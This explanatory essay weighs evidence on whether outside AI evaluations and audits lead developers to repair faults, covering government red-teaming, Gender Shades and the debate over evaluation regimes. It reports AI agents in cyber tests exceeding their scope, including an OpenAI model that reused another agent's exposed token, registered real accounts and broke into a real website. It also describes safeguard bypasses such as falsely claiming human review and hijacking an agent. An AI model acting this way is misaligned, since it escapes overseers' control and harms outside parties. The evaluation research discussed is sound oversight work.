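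AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led OpenAI to change the product, how it enforced its rules or how it trained its classifiers. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, developing an attack that worked on a wide range of requests set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

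Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI early versions of the classifiers that protect its models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers could get past the classifiers by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the content. Anthropic patched that weakness. After the testers found another attack, it redesigned the safeguard instead of blocking only that attack.

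CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent after its public release. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent could control the computer systems the agent was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

These cases are compatible with the 86% figure. Evaluators may never publish what they tell a company in private, so findings that led to quick repairs may be missing from the 449 reports. But companies choose which collaborations to write about and have little reason to describe a warning they ignored. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the work took place but refers readers to the companies' posts for details.

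The companies also gave up fairly little by making the repairs, since a stronger safeguard makes a product easier to sell. Neither company describes cancelling or delaying a release because of what the government testers found. Repairs to one safeguard also do not necessarily protect another. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI later found a single method of getting past GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks. The method worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test.

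### The audit that named three companies

Some of the best evidence that a public audit can lead to repairs comes from the case of Gender Shades, a study that in 2017 tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. The researchers told the companies about the results privately that December and named them publicly in February 2018.

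Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
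| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

Face analysis was advancing quickly, so the three named companies might have improved without the audit, and their improvement alone wouldn't prove much. But Amazon and Kairos, which the audit hadn't named, could draw on the same advances, and in 2018 their gaps were still about as large as those of the named companies had been in 2017. General progress is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement. IBM and Microsoft also mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions.

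The comparison has weaknesses. Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too, from an even worse starting point. It covered only five companies, and the ones named in the first audit weren't chosen at random. Kairos had also responded publicly to that audit, so the audit had influenced it too, which would tend to make the audit's effect look smaller.

Amazon's later results strengthen the case. Amazon was also publicly named after the 2018 test, and it released a new version. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested three companies' programs in October 2019 with a new set of celebrity photographs. The gap in accuracy between groups was 0.5 points for Amazon, 0.25 for Microsoft and 19.1 for Clarifai, which no earlier audit had publicly tested on this task. The new photographs may have been easier or harder than the old ones, so the fall in Amazon's gap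 from 31.4 to 0.5 points isn't an exact measure of its improvement. But the small gaps on new photographs make it less likely that the companies had only tuned their programs to the original test.

The improvement didn't extend to other tasks. When the same programs guessed people's ages, the gaps were 29.5 points for Microsoft and 29.1 for Amazon. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may push companies to improve their programs only on tasks that outsiders have publicly tested.

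### Study designs that could settle more

A regulator could get stronger evidence by introducing audits in stages. With 300 products, it could randomly assign 100 to be audited in each of three years. Products not yet audited would serve as the comparison group. General progress would affect audited and unaudited products alike, so the regulator would not mistake it for an effect of the audits. Every product would eventually face an audit, which is easier to defend than exempting some permanently.

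Staged audits are harder to interpret when products share a model. Hundreds of products may run on one model, and if an audit of one product led the developer to repair the model, the products still waiting for an audit would improve too. The audit would then seem to have no effect. The regulator could avoid this by drawing lots among models instead of products, but there may be too few models for a useful comparison. Staged audits are therefore better suited to faults in how companies build and configure products than to faults in the underlying models.

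If there are too few auditors to cover every product, the regulator could choose products for audit at random and leave the rest unaudited. In either design, it shouldn't simply count reported incidents, because auditors may uncover incidents that would otherwise stay hidden, making audited products look worse. A separate team should test all the products in the same way at the end, much as independent teams repeated the pollution measurements in Gujarat.

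The number of products a trial needs depends on how common the harm is. If audits halve the share of products with a serious incident from 20% to 10% a year, a trial needs about 200 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If audits halve the share from 2% to 1%, the trial needs about 2,300 in each group. No trial of this kind could directly measure an effect on catastrophes. A trial could measure how many known faults remain after a year, which is weaker evidence about harm but much easier to obtain.

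Simulations can help regulators decide which rules to try. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) presents a simulation that can test independent evaluation, mandatory disclosure and legal liability. The results of any such simulation depend on what its designers assume about how companies respond, and real trials would need to measure those responses.

Retesting after a repair is simpler and needs only one company. Huo quotes Patricia Paskov of AVERI, who describes evaluation as part of a cycle of tests, fixes and further tests before a decision on release. A good retest uses both the old attacks and new ones. For example, if half of all attacks succeeded before the repair, and afterwards the old ones always fail but 45% of new ones succeed, the developer has blocked the known attacks but left most of the weakness.

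Testers also need access to the system with and without its safeguards, to see how much the safeguards help. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that outside evaluators mostly saw only the protected versions. OpenAI and Anthropic have since said they gave government testers unprotected versions as well.

A recent retest by OpenAI shows what evidence can be missing. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO) got four popular chatbots to provide information that could help plan an attack. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later gave its newer GPT-6 Astra model the requests behind 325 responses. The new model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives.

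This is encouraging but limited evidence. The investigators had succeeded by working around initial refusals. Replaying their old requests doesn't show whether they would succeed again if they adapted to the new model's replies. OpenAI ran the check itself, and the GAO withheld the prompts for safety reasons, so other researchers can't repeat it. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the GAO also agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance.

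### How testing can do harm

A test can increase harm by making people too confident. If the audit in the first table removed 18% of faults and all faults were equally harmful, each use of the product would cause 18% less harm on average. But if the clean report also led people to use the product 30% more, total harm would rise by about 7%. A 22% increase in use would cancel the benefit.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies often report strong scores on tests of dangerous abilities and then call the model safe without explaining why the scores support that conclusion. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) concludes that evaluations alone can't establish whether a model is safe, and that they need support from other tools such as incident reporting and monitoring after release.

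Raji and colleagues had a similar worry about proposed American laws that would have used audits such as Gender Shades to accredit facial recognition. A program could have passed an audit of gender classification while remaining much worse at guessing the ages of darker-skinned women. They also argue that auditing a task can make the task seem acceptable. Gender classification can harm transgender people even when the program is accurate by the audit's standard.

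Fixing a problem found by an audit can cause other harm. After Gender Shades, IBM built a more diverse collection of faces from photographs on Flickr. The photographs were free for public use, but the people in them hadn't agreed to appear in a facial recognition dataset.

Tests of powerful models can also directly affect outsiders. OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) describes two cases from the summer of 2026. In one, AISI deliberately gave AI agents internet access during a simulated cyberattack, and found 19 events in which the agents went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved an OpenAI model, which reused an access token that another agent had left exposed and registered accounts with real companies. AISI detected the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour.

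The other case involved Irregular, a security firm that tests models for OpenAI. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, and a model broke into the real website. These incidents are a reason to isolate tests better, but isolation can make them less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access to make the conditions more like those of a real attack.

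### The dispute over evaluation regimes

Alfour argues in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* that these regimes do more harm than good. Alfour's campaign group, ControlAI, works to prevent human extinction from AI. Alfour thinks that outside evaluations help only if a law obliges companies to act on the results, that no such law exists, and that work on evaluations takes effort away from passing one.

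Alfour also objects that evaluators let companies continue until someone shows that a particular system is dangerous. Because leading experts have warned of extinction, Alfour argues that companies should have to prove their work is safe before continuing. The essay quotes AISI's statement that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety.

Critics of the essay answered that AI laws exist in the European Union, California, New York and elsewhere, and that evaluators helped bring them about. They also pointed out that legislators find it hard to require a test that nobody has developed. Alfour's objection still partly applies to the newer laws. Illinois, for example, will require audits but lets each developer decide which capabilities count as dangerous.

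In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim considers both trusting evaluations and ignoring them obvious mistakes. Manheim lists many faults in evaluations, including that developers often aim for high scores on known tests. Keeping a test private reduces this problem but also prevents the public from examining the method. Manheim still favors using evaluations, arguing that policymakers would otherwise decide without evidence and that even a bad evaluation gives some information.

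The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Manheim accepts that information is worthless, in a formal sense, if it changes nobody's actions, and wants clear rules about what companies must do with evaluation results. The papers disagree mainly about whether evaluations are worth doing before those rules exist.

The evidence gives each of them some support. The 86% figure fits Alfour's belief that companies can usually leave findings without a public answer. But OpenAI and Anthropic repaired safeguards after voluntary tests. Evaluations can therefore be useful without a legal duty to act, at least when the repair is cheap and also helps the company. Those cases don't show that a voluntary evaluation would stop a profitable release, which is what Alfour cares about most.

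Manheim's claim that a bad evaluation is better than none is true only if readers know how bad the evaluation is. The pollution audits in Gujarat were almost uninformative, and anyone who trusted a passing result would have been worse off than someone who ignored it.

Alfour's claim that evaluations crowd out regulation is harder to check. Evaluation work and AI laws have grown over the same few years. One would expect this if evaluators helped the laws pass, but stronger laws might have come sooner without the evaluators.

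Requiring developers to respond to evaluators' findings would answer part of Alfour's objection while keeping the tests that Manheim defends. Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as transport and finance. For instance, a developer might have a fixed period to say publicly whether it will repair a fault, dispute the finding or accept the risk. The evaluator would then retest the system. Sensitive details could go to a regulator instead of being published. This wouldn't satisfy Alfour, because a developer could still choose to accept a serious risk, but it would create a record of the unpublicised repairs that Casper and colleagues could not count.
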